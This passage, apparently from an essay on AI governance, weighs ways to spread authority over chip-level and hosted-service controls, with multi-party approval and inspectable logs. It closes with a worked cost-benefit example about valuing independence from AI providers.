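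Control could be spread in several ways. Gomes suggests safeguards for controls built into chips, which would also suit hosted services. Several parties would have to approve an enforcement action, and a log that nobody can secretly alter would record it. Rules would expire unless renewed, and civil-society groups could inspect the logs and challenge decisions. Leicht wants Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share authority with the security services. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

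People will still disagree about how much independence from providers is worth, and acceptance tests can't settle that. In the example, someone who valued it at 35 units more than the table allows for would put the cost of the restriction at 75 units and oppose it, because it prevents only 70 units of harm.
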